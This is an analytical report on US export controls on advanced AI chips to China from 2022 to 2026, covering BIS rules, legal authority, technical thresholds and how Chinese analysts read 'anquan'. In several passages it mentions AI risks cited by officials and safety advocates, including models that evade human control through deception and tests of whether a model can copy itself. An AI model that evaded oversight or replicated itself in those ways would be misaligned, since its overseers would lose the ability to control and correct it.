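# Official and safety-based reasons for US chip export controls, and how Chinese analysts read the difference

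## How the chip controls work and what "safety" means in the dispute

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Such export controls are legal limits on sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government license. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. It first justified the chip controls by citing China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance.

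Many researchers, organizations and company leaders outside the government support the same controls on other grounds. These safety advocates argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that limiting access to chips makes one less likely. Chinese officials and analysts commonly describe the controls as containment (*ezhi*, 遏制), a policy of holding back China's overall rise, and some of them regard AI safety as a cover for it. Judging between these accounts depends partly on law, because the legal form of a control shapes the reasons officials give for it, and partly on vocabulary, because "safety" has several meanings in English and no exact equivalent in Chinese.

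### From a listed chip to a license

BIS lists controlled goods in the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code and a technical description, and the regulations require a license to export the item to certain destinations. An exporter who wants to ship a listed item to one of them applies to BIS, which decides under a published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good cause. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application without that presumption.

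The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) began the current controls with a rule that added two entries to its control list, 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The rule required a license to send either one to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. Chipmaking equipment bound for plants in China that belong to American or allied companies got case-by-case review. Other parts of the rule did not depend on the list alone. Americans needed a license to help Chinese plants make the most advanced chips, even if they could not tell what the chips were for, and "foreign direct product" provisions extended the controls to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

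Each rule opens with a preamble in which BIS states its reasons. Whether a buyer needs a license depends on the chip and the destination, not on those reasons, so a Chinese hospital that orders a 3A090 chip to read X-rays faces the same requirement as a missile institute. Congress exempted export rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments, so BIS does not have to defend its reasons in public before it issues a rule. The preamble is therefore the main official record of why a control exists, and BIS wrote it to justify a decision it had already made.

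The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change export controls substantially without changing the list of controlled items. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the review policy for exports to China of the H200, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The H200 stayed on the list and still needed a license for China, but BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. For example, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and a seller's shipments to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. BIS still presumes it will deny a license for an H200 sent to China from a third country.

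The technical descriptions matter because chip designers build to them. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, after 2022 Nvidia legally designed chips for the Chinese market that stayed below the original test's limit on how fast chips exchange data with one another. In October 2023 BIS dropped that limit and relied on two other measures. Total processing performance (TPP) reflects how many operations a chip can perform per second, and performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters. A data center chip needs a regular license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92.

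A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 needs a license if its area is 300 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 6.7. If its area is 800 square millimeters, its density is 2.5 and it falls outside the control. BIS used the density test to stop buyers from assembling many weaker chips into a powerful cluster, without also restricting old or inefficient models.

For years these controls did not apply to renting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a foreign data center even if it could not import them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricted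 this. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese companies a large volume of computing power. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, equal to 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800 each.

In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed an executive order and replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, so "SI" in the text means AI, not a more powerful technology. BIS issued the rule but stated in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The reasons in a BIS preamble may therefore come from other parts of the government.

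### What the 2018 Act allows

BIS issues these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which sets out their permitted purposes in section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The government may restrict items that would harm US national security by adding significantly to another country's military potential. It may also restrict items when necessary to significantly further US foreign policy. It must first consider the effect on the American economy and go no further than necessary.

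The law also gives a more detailed list of purposes. BIS may control goods to prevent their use in weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. It may also use controls to preserve the "qualitative military superiority of the United States", strengthen the defense industrial base and serve foreign policy, in which Congress included protecting human rights and promoting democracy. The reasons BIS gave in October 2022 closely match this list, with surveillance treated as a human rights issue.

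Paragraph (3) of the same section, the most relevant to the charge of containment, states that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Congress tied that leadership to the competitiveness of Americans in world markets and required the government to keep checking that export controls do not damage it. Although the quoted phrase alone seems to make staying ahead of China a security goal in itself, the full paragraph protects Nvidia's foreign sales at least as much as it justifies stopping them. The next section of the U.S. Code also directs the president to maintain American leadership in science and technology when exercising these powers. Officials can cite leadership to justify either tighter or looser controls, and BIS invoked "technological superiority" in the rule that eased sales of the H200.

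Section 4811 does not mention AI systems that their developers cannot control. A terrorist's use of AI falls easily under the listed purposes, but an accident with a runaway system could fall only under the broad terms "national security" and "foreign policy". Officials who draft a preamble therefore have a legal reason to write about weapons and armies, whatever else worries them. If a rule does not mention AI catastrophe, that is only weak evidence that nobody had it in mind. Congress also did not list slowing a rival's economy among the purposes of export control, so officials are unlikely to state that aim in a preamble, even if they hold it.

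### Why the controls target chips

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, takes a lot of compute, the processing power that advanced chips supply. It also takes data, skilled people and good algorithms, but governments have trouble stopping those at a border. Researchers publish algorithms, and anyone can copy a file. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects with measurable performance, and a frontier model needs thousands of them.

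Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs the largest share of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells the lithography machines needed for the finest circuits. Companies throughout the supply chain use American design software and equipment, which lets Washington regulate factories outside its territory. CSET gives the example of a Chinese firm that designs a powerful chip with American software and needs a BIS license to send the design file to TSMC. TSMC has no tool that screens incoming files for TPP, so BIS requires foundries to investigate further when a design has both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use.

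The controls never covered the whole chip supply chain. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists what remained open to China, including some advanced chips under license, older chip technology, open-source technology and the training of Chinese staff. The controls are also imprecise, because they limit how much computing a buyer can do but not what the buyer uses it for. BIS made a small correction in November 2026, when it exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies from the remote-access requirement. In 2023, CSET called it an open question how far the controls would slow China's use of AI for weapons.

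### Four dangers from one cluster

Chips are used for every kind of AI work, so people with quite different fears can support the same control. Suppose a Chinese company fills a data center with ten thousand advanced chips and trains a frontier model there.

The Chinese military might use the model to select targets, or borrow the chips to simulate nuclear warheads. In both cases, the harm would come from a state's deliberate military use of the technology.

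Individuals or groups could misuse a model without the involvement of any such government. If the company published its model, or thieves stole it, a small group might use it to build a biological weapon. Beijing would have as much reason to fear that as Washington.

The model might also act against its developers' intentions in a way that they cannot correct. Safety advocates call this loss of control, and they aim to prevent it through alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Loss of control could happen without anyone meaning harm, and it could happen in the United States as well as in China. The location matters only to the extent that one developer takes more care than another.

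Some safety advocates count domination by one power as another catastrophic risk. Whoever controls the cluster might gain so large a lead that no other country, and no opposition at home, could resist. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who includes authoritarian governments' use of AI to shape public opinion among the catastrophic risks. But the dominant power could be any country, so if the United States keeps the chips out of China, an analyst in Beijing may see a greater risk of American domination.

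Removing the chips would affect all four dangers, which helps to explain why speakers group them under "safety" or "security". Other remedies would affect only some of them. For example, letting foreign experts inspect how the company tests its models might reduce the risk of losing control of a model, but it would not change the army's use of the cluster.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

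English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection against enemies. Chinese has one ordinary word for both, *anquan* (安全). Food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. The phrase *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全) can mean AI safety, AI security or both, so a translator has to choose.

Translating *anquan* as "safety" or "security" can change who is being criticized. For example, a Chinese commentator might write that Washington uses AI *anquan* as a pretext. If this is translated as "AI safety", the commentator appears to be attacking people who warn about uncontrollable systems. With "AI security", the remark becomes a familiar complaint about the national security reasons in BIS rules and does not concern safety advocates. A translator can tell which was meant only from the surrounding text.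 Translation into Chinese creates a similar problem. When an American researcher's speech on AI safety appears in Chinese, readers see the same word that is used in "national security" and cannot tell from it alone that the speaker meant accidents.

The same problem arises with documents that seem to show agreement. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the official English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need for safeguards. Colville disagrees, pointing to standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025, to which ten of the 17 signatories contributed. The standards list 31 *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top.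 He thinks this shows that Chinese companies understand *anquan* mainly as political security.

Colville's evidence is good for chatbots on the Chinese market, which must meet the regulator's standards before release. When the China Media Project asked three Chinese models about Uyghur cultural exchange programs, two gave only stock praise of government policy. His evidence is weaker for the pledge, because a company can censor its chatbot as the law requires and also test its strongest model for dangerous abilities. Colville grants that companies have varying internal benchmarks. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both censorship and this testing, so the word alone doesn't show whether a Chinese text about AI concerns censorship, cyberattacks, rogue systems or all of them.

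### The main measures since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly widened the controls, but it has reversed course several times. The largest reversal concerned the January 2025 diffusion rule, formally the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which the law firm Miller & Chevalier describes as a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. BIS dropped it before companies had to comply. The Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates, remains on hold under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The change on the H200 began with a presidential announcement, which the law firm Pillsbury dates to December 8, 2025, more than a month before BIS issued the rule.

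| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | BIS requires licenses for advanced chips, supercomputer uses and chipmaking equipment bound for China |
| October 17, 2023 | BIS rewrites the chip thresholds and extends the controls to 43 more countries and to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries |
| December 2, 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes the diffusion rule |
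| April 2025 | The US government requires a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | The US government tells Nvidia that it will grant licenses for the H20 |
| September 30, 2025 | BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule |
| November 10, 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year |
| December 8, 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China for a 25 percent fee to the US government |
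| January 15, 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review |
| November 9, 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to January 10, 2027 |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS restricts remote access, adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the diffusion rule |

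## What the US rules of 2022 to 2024 gave as reasons

BIS issued large rules on chips for China in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and explained each in a preamble. It argued mainly that the Chinese state could use more computing power to modernize its armed forces, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. Over time, BIS devoted more of its argument to AI. In December 2024 it also cited a danger that many safety advocates stress, that AI could help people without expert training build weapons of mass destruction. It had also written about AI that evades human control in a proposed rule for American companies that September.

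### October 2022: from chips to weapons

The official argument starts with the supercomputers that advanced chips make possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations per second in a space of up to 41,600 cubic feet. China was developing "exascale" machines, about ten times faster than that minimum, and had announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. BIS argued that China was already using advanced computing in ways that threatened the United States, and gave examples from military operations, weapons design and surveillance.

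BIS wrote that these systems helped Chinese forces plan, organize supplies and make decisions faster and more accurately in military operations. It said they also improved autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and cognitive electronic warfare, in which software learns to recognize and counter an enemy's radio and radar signals. By this reasoning, better computing could give China an advantage even if its ships and missiles stayed the same.

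Weapons designers use computing power to calculate how a nuclear warhead explodes or how a missile behaves at more than five times the speed of sound, and good simulations can replace some physical tests. To explain why it thought the matter urgent, BIS quoted an April 2021 assessment by US intelligence agencies that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

BIS cited specific cases to support the link to weapons. In 2015 it had restricted sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors to build the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. BIS believed these machines were used in work on nuclear explosives. In 2019 it restricted five organizations involved in exascale computing with military ties. In 2021 it added seven more, including the chip designer Phytium, for supporting China's military or its weapons programs.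 According to BIS, such organizations had the kind of computing facilities that engineers use to design stealth technology, space planes and hypersonic missiles.

These cases support the control on supercomputers better than the control on AI chips. Simulations of nuclear explosions generally need 64-bit numbers, which is why BIS used 64-bit calculations in its main test for a supercomputer. AI training mostly uses shorter numbers. In BIS's example, a chip reached the AI chip control's processing threshold if it could perform 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The case for restricting AI chips therefore depended more on military AI and surveillance, for which BIS listed uses but did not describe particular systems.

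BIS wrote that China used advanced AI tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". This was a foreign policy reason more than a military one. BIS based the presumption of denial for license applications partly on the American interest in promoting human rights abroad. The rule also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations that BIS had already listed, including the facial recognition software companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. For these three companies, BIS kept case-by-case review for items needed to detect and treat infectious disease.

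Export regulations also require a formal "reason for control" for each listed item. BIS chose "regional stability" for the new chip entries, along with "anti-terrorism" for countries such as Iran and North Korea. It imposed the regional stability control without waiting for allies and promised to replace it if an international export control group adopted a common control.

### Why BIS restricted a whole country

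BIS's main reason for going beyond refusing sales to named military buyers was military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian and defense sectors.

The older controls on help for foreign weapons programs generally applied only if an American knew that their work would contribute to one. For example, an American engineer who services a machine in a Chinese chip plant that supplies both phone makers and missile builders may have no way to know where the next batch of chips will go, so the older controls might never apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that military-civil fusion made such uncertainty more common, so it required a license for American help to China's advanced chip plants, whoever their customers were.

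Lists of named buyers also left a gap because many supercomputer parts contain American technology but are made outside the United States, where BIS's ordinary controls did not reach them. BIS also cited past cases in which chips designed by Chinese organizations had ended up in military use. A rule covering all of China and some foreign-made goods was harder to evade. BIS expected the rule to add about 1,700 license applications a year.

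This is mainly an argument about enforcement. BIS had to show only that sellers cannot reliably tell which Chinese companies work for the military, not that most of them do. That is plausible for chips, which are small and easy to resell. But the argument itself sets no limit on what to control, because armies also use trucks, steel and ordinary software. BIS set the limit with technical thresholds, which left most chips outside the strictest controls.

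BIS did think it could trust some users in China, since it offered case-by-case review to plants owned by American and allied companies. A Chinese company with no military customers still faced a presumption of denial, so the effect on it was much the same whether officials wanted to slow the Chinese military or the Chinese economy.

BIS came closer to the second aim when it wrote about chipmaking. It stated that China's ability to produce advanced chips at home would be contrary to American security and foreign policy interests. BIS still gave a military reason, that such chips could go into weapons, but it wanted to prevent an industrial ability that China would also use for phones, cars and medical equipment.

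### October 2023: AI models enter the argument

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the chip thresholds and answered public comments on the 2022 rule. In 2022 it had treated AI mainly as one use of fast computers, but in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) it made AI models a separate step in its argument. BIS reasoned that developers train advanced models on advanced chips, and that these models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It added that China wanted such models to help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

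The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a second rule the same day, on chipmaking equipment. It later summarized the reasons for that rule in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), where it listed advanced AI systems among the emerging technologies of concern, along with autonomous weapons, cyberweapons and hypersonics.

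This widened the official case, because a general AI model has no fixed purpose. Unlike a radar jammer, which is plainly military equipment, the same model might translate documents, write software and help to plan an attack. If a capable model is itself a security concern, so is any large purchase of the chips needed to train one. But the harms BIS cited in 2023 were still those of weapons and surveillance.

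In its introduction to the 2023 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it had tried not to undercut American leadership or interfere unduly with trade. It then also cited the paragraph on that leadership in the 2018 export control law, in this case as a reason to keep the controls narrow.

Some of the 43 comments BIS received said the first rule was too broad. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that it would hurt American industry and that foreign companies, including Chinese ones, would pick up the lost sales. BIS replied that it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible. Other commenters asked for more time before such rules took effect. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire important chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

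One commenter asked BIS to publish the policy reasons for its existing controls on electronics and computers, or at least share them with its industry advisory committees, arguing that companies could give better advice if they knew what each control was for. BIS considered the request somewhat outside the scope of the 2022 rule. The exchange suggests that even companies that worked closely with BIS did not find its published reasons specific enough.

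### December 2024: memory, chip plants and non-experts

The December 2024 rule covered high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in almost all chips for advanced AI data centers. If memory is too slow, part of a fast processor's computing power goes unused. BIS based the limit on a memory stack's data rate divided by its area, so that buyers could not avoid the control by combining many smaller stacks. For example, a stack of 100 square millimeters is controlled if it moves more than 200 gigabytes per second. BIS noted that every stack then in production exceeded the limit.

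The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the memory control by saying that AI models and supercomputers could support advanced military and intelligence work, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It justified the equipment controls in more detail, writing that large AI models could review large volumes of information and reduce them to points a commander could act on, which might "alter the nature of warfare". It said the models could also make it easier to develop cyberweapons and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

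The reference to non-experts brought the official case closer to that of safety advocates. The Chinese military already has nuclear weapons experts, so a model that helps beginners would be more useful to terrorists, criminals and small groups, a danger safety advocates call misuse risk. However, BIS did not explain in these passages how a model trained in China would reach such people, or whether it worried more about publication, theft or deliberate transfer, which would each call for different precautions.

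BIS also wrote more openly about China's chip industry. It described the efforts of Chinese leaders to build an "independent and controllable" industry that did not need foreign suppliers, and cited Chinese state media that had called chips the "main battlefield" of military-civil fusion. In BIS's account, China needed this industry to achieve its goal of a world-class military by 2049. Controls on equipment would therefore hold back military modernization by limiting the production of advanced chips. Chinese companies still relied on imported high-bandwidth memory for their own AI chips, and BIS wrote that it wanted to "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". ("PRC" stands for the People's Republic of China.)

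This reason comes closest to containment of any in these rules. BIS openly aimed to hold back an industry, and it listed damage to the "technology leadership" of the United States and its allies as one effect of China's plans. In 2023 it had cited leadership as a reason for restraint.

The details of the rule suggest a narrower aim than holding back China's whole economy. BIS created a license exception that let certain restricted plants buy equipment for older chips, subject to monitoring, although only one plant qualified at first. Another exception allowed some memory to go to packaging plants in China that American or allied companies owned and operated. BIS said it designed the controls to affect advanced chip production without significantly disrupting global commercial supply chains. The exceptions fit an effort to restrict one strategic industry, which goes further than denying China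 weapons parts.

BIS extended its controls abroad because Chinese companies had continued to buy chipmaking equipment from other countries, and much of that equipment contained chips made with American tools. BIS concluded that these tools were so common in chip plants that exporters should presume any chip was made with at least one of them. Foreign equipment containing even one chip could therefore fall under American rules when it was bound for certain listed Chinese companies.

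### Safety language in a rule for American companies

Between the second and third of these rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to collect information from American AI developers under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed on October 30, 2023. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required quarterly notices from any company that planned to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. A cluster at the proposed speed threshold could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

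The order and the proposal concerned "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety. BIS's definition gave three examples of such risks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last is close to what safety advocates mean by loss of control.

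BIS also wanted the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy or spread itself. It warned that products containing AI might behave unpredictably and cause "dangerous accidents". Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, signed this proposal as well as the October 2022 chip rule.

The table compares how BIS wrote about AI in the four texts.

| Text | Dangers that BIS linked to AI | Alignment, loss of control, accidents or catastrophic risk |
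|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule, full text | Military operations, weapons design, surveillance | None. "Alignment" refers only to the drafting of regulations and the positioning of chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 chip rule, introduction | Better weapons and surveillance through AI models | None in the introduction |
| September 2024 proposal, full text | Weapons made by non-experts, cyberattacks, unreliable military products | "Evasion of human control", self-replication and "dangerous accidents", but neither alignment nor catastrophic risk by name |
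| December 2024 rule, reasons for the memory and equipment controls | Military and intelligence uses, weapons made by non-experts, cyberattacks, surveillance | None in these passages. The closest phrase is "increasingly autonomous capabilities" |

The absence of safety language in the October 2022 rule is weak evidence of what officials believed, because BIS issued the rule before the release of ChatGPT and a year before the executive order, when few government documents discussed loss of control. But the rule is evidence against one version of the Chinese complaint, that fear of uncontrollable AI was a cover for the original controls, because BIS openly justified them by military rivalry and human rights.

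A better comparison is between two texts from late 2024, the September definition and the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) December justification for the memory control. Both use almost the same words about non-experts and cyberattacks. The December text leaves out the definition's third example, evasion of human control, and lists military, intelligence and surveillance uses instead. BIS plainly knew of that concern by then and had language for it, so ignorance cannot explain the difference.

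A likely explanation is that the September proposal had a different legal basis. The 2018 export control law does not mention uncontrollable AI, while the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about whether American industry can support national defense. BIS also noted that the executive order dictated much of what companies would have to report. Much of the safety language therefore came from the White House and may not reflect BIS's own view of the danger.

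Even in the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued from military needs. It wrote that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were already using AI, and that the government needed to know whether new models were reliable enough for them. It was concerned about accidents partly because they could injure or kill people during defense work. BIS also considered it essential that the American defense industry could use the most capable models, because other countries were trying to do the same. In the export rules, it had treated the Chinese military's use of AI as a reason to withhold chips.

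The proposal would have required an American company with a powerful cluster to answer questions about its security and safety tests, but would not have limited how many chips it could buy or what it could train. A Chinese company generally could not get the most advanced chips, however carefully it tested its models. This difference makes sense if the main danger is a foreign military, but less sense if it is an accident, which could also happen in an American data center.

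BIS accepted comments on the proposal until October 11, 2024, but did not issue a final rule before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The quarterly reporting requirement never took effect. BIS had used its existing powers to send developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place.

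## Official reasons since January 2025

Five days before President Trump took office in January 2025, BIS published its most far-reaching AI rule and explained at length why it considered advanced models dangerous. The new administration dropped the rule that May. Officials then cited American leadership in AI to justify their main decisions, and in January 2026 they gave it as a reason to consider selling chips to China that BIS had previously withheld. Concern about what a model could do seemed to return in June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two American models, but the department never published its reasons.

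### Misuse anywhere in the world

The rules of 2022 to 2024 restricted chip exports to China and a few dozen other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license for advanced chips sent anywhere, though it exempted many orders. It also restricted the export of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A developer would have needed a license to send most countries the weights of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, unless the weights were already public.

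The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its account of the dangers on two government reports from 2024. In February, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, assessed that AI models could support advanced military and intelligence work, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. In April, the Department of Homeland Security found that AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop for both governments and other groups. BIS added the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could supply protocols and troubleshooting advice that would let people without expertise design and produce a weapon at low cost.

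Weapons built by non-experts and cyberattacks by criminals are misuse risks, which safety advocates also fear. BIS had already used nearly the same list in December 2024 to justify its export control on memory, but it did not explain how a dangerous model would reach a small group.

In the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the risk that model weights could be stolen or diverted. A terrorist organization that obtained them could keep the model's full abilities permanently. Anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers, so one leak might be impossible to undo. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with dangerous tasks. BIS therefore set a presumption of denial for exporting weights to most countries and required strict security where companies stored them abroad.

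The same reasoning applies even more strongly to models published for anyone to download, but BIS left those out. It wrote that nobody was known to have published a model trained above the threshold, that the best published models were weaker than the best private ones, and that small companies and safety researchers benefited from published models. It judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now". BIS also exempted any private model weaker than the best published one, since a thief would have no reason to steal it. The control would therefore have started at a higher level each time a developer published a model stronger than the previous best.

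The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not mention AI that escapes human control anywhere in the preamble to the export rule. It had named that danger four months earlier in its reporting proposal for American developers, which used the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its closest reference in the export rule was a quotation from a memorandum in which President Biden warned that harm "could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. This warning could cover anything from a faulty medical tool to a system that resists correction, and BIS did not tie any requirement to it.

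BIS came closer to safety advocates' reasoning when it explained the purpose of delay. It said that slowing the worldwide spread of the strongest model weights and largest clusters would leave time to understand each generation of models and for "the development of safety mitigations." Approved data center companies outside the closest allied countries could build clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need.

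A year's delay would help if someone used it to test the newest models. But the rule did not require American developers to run such tests, and BIS's separate plan to collect their results never took effect. The delay would also have kept American developers a generation ahead.

### "American rails"

The White House stated this second aim openly in a fact sheet released with the rule, writing that it was essential not to "offshore" AI and to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". That sentence directly follows a paragraph on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and surveillance, and the fact sheet presents both aims as matters of national security.

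In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the 2018 export control law's passage about technological leadership. It concluded that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and treated this as a reason to allow exports. The White House also used leadership as a reason for limits, and described one provision as "keeping frontier training at home".

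The table shows what BIS would have allowed different buyers. The chip counts are the White House's equivalents.

| Buyer | Allowance under the diffusion rule |
|---|---|
| Companies based in 18 close allies and partners, for use there | No license, if they certify that they will follow the conditions |
| Any buyer outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo | 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 advanced chips |
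| All ordinary license holders in one other country, such as India or Switzerland | 790 million TPP in total through 2027, or about 50,000 chips, and up to twice that if their government gives security assurances |
| An approved data center company in such a country | A limit that rises from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to about 5.1 billion in 2027, or 320,000 chips |
| An approved company from the United States or a close ally | Up to 25 percent of its AI computing power outside those countries and 7 percent in any one of them; American companies keep at least half at home |
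| Buyers in China | No change |

The new reasons therefore served mostly to justify limits on countries other than China. BIS defended these limits by pointing to Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries abroad. That is a good reason to screen buyers in Switzerland and keep records of their chips, but a weaker reason to make an American cloud company keep half of its computing power in the United States when it could build in Norway or Japan under the same security rules. BIS argued that some risk of theft existed even in allied countries. But limiting where trusted companies build also protects a national industry, and the White House described the limit partly in those terms.

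### Why the Trump administration dropped the rule

BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged diplomatic relations, and it promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" instead. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, also quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a simpler one that "ensures American AI dominance".

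These objections concern cost, complexity and relations with other countries, not the danger of advanced models. BIS did not dispute the intelligence assessment about non-experts and weapons. Both administrations wanted other countries to use American technology, and they differed mainly over how to achieve this. A cap of 50,000 chips could work against that aim if it led a country to buy the rest from someone else.

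BIS did not relax the controls on China that day. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that came with the announcement. One dealt with chips used to train AI models and another with preventing chip diversion. The third explained how General Prohibition 10, a ban on dealing in goods connected with an export violation, applies to China's own advanced chips.

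A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations while BIS declined to enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. If so, the Commerce Department had to submit it to Congress, which could vote to overturn it. The department told GAO that it had only "initiated" a rescission and taken no final action. As Pillsbury explains, GAO accepted this argument about the planned repeal but found that the instruction not to enforce the diffusion rule was a rule, which BIS had not submitted to Congress.

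BIS also struggled to write a replacement. In its regulatory agenda, it had promised a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a rule to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it on March 13. Miller & Chevalier noted in its mid-2026 review that BIS had still not formally rescinded the diffusion rule. For more than a year, a press release was the main official explanation for abandoning that rule, the widest AI export control so far.

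### Leadership as a reason to sell the H200

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the Nvidia H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, this time in a rule with a preamble. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That includes AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, as long as they were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which a data center chip needs a license regardless of its performance density.

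In two sentences of background, BIS cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and found the change necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". It did not explain how selling chips to China would preserve that leadership. The argument might be that the sales pay for Nvidia's research, or that Chinese developers who can buy American chips have less reason to switch to Chinese ones, but BIS made neither case. It still classed the change as a security measure, which exempted the rule from an executive order on deregulation.

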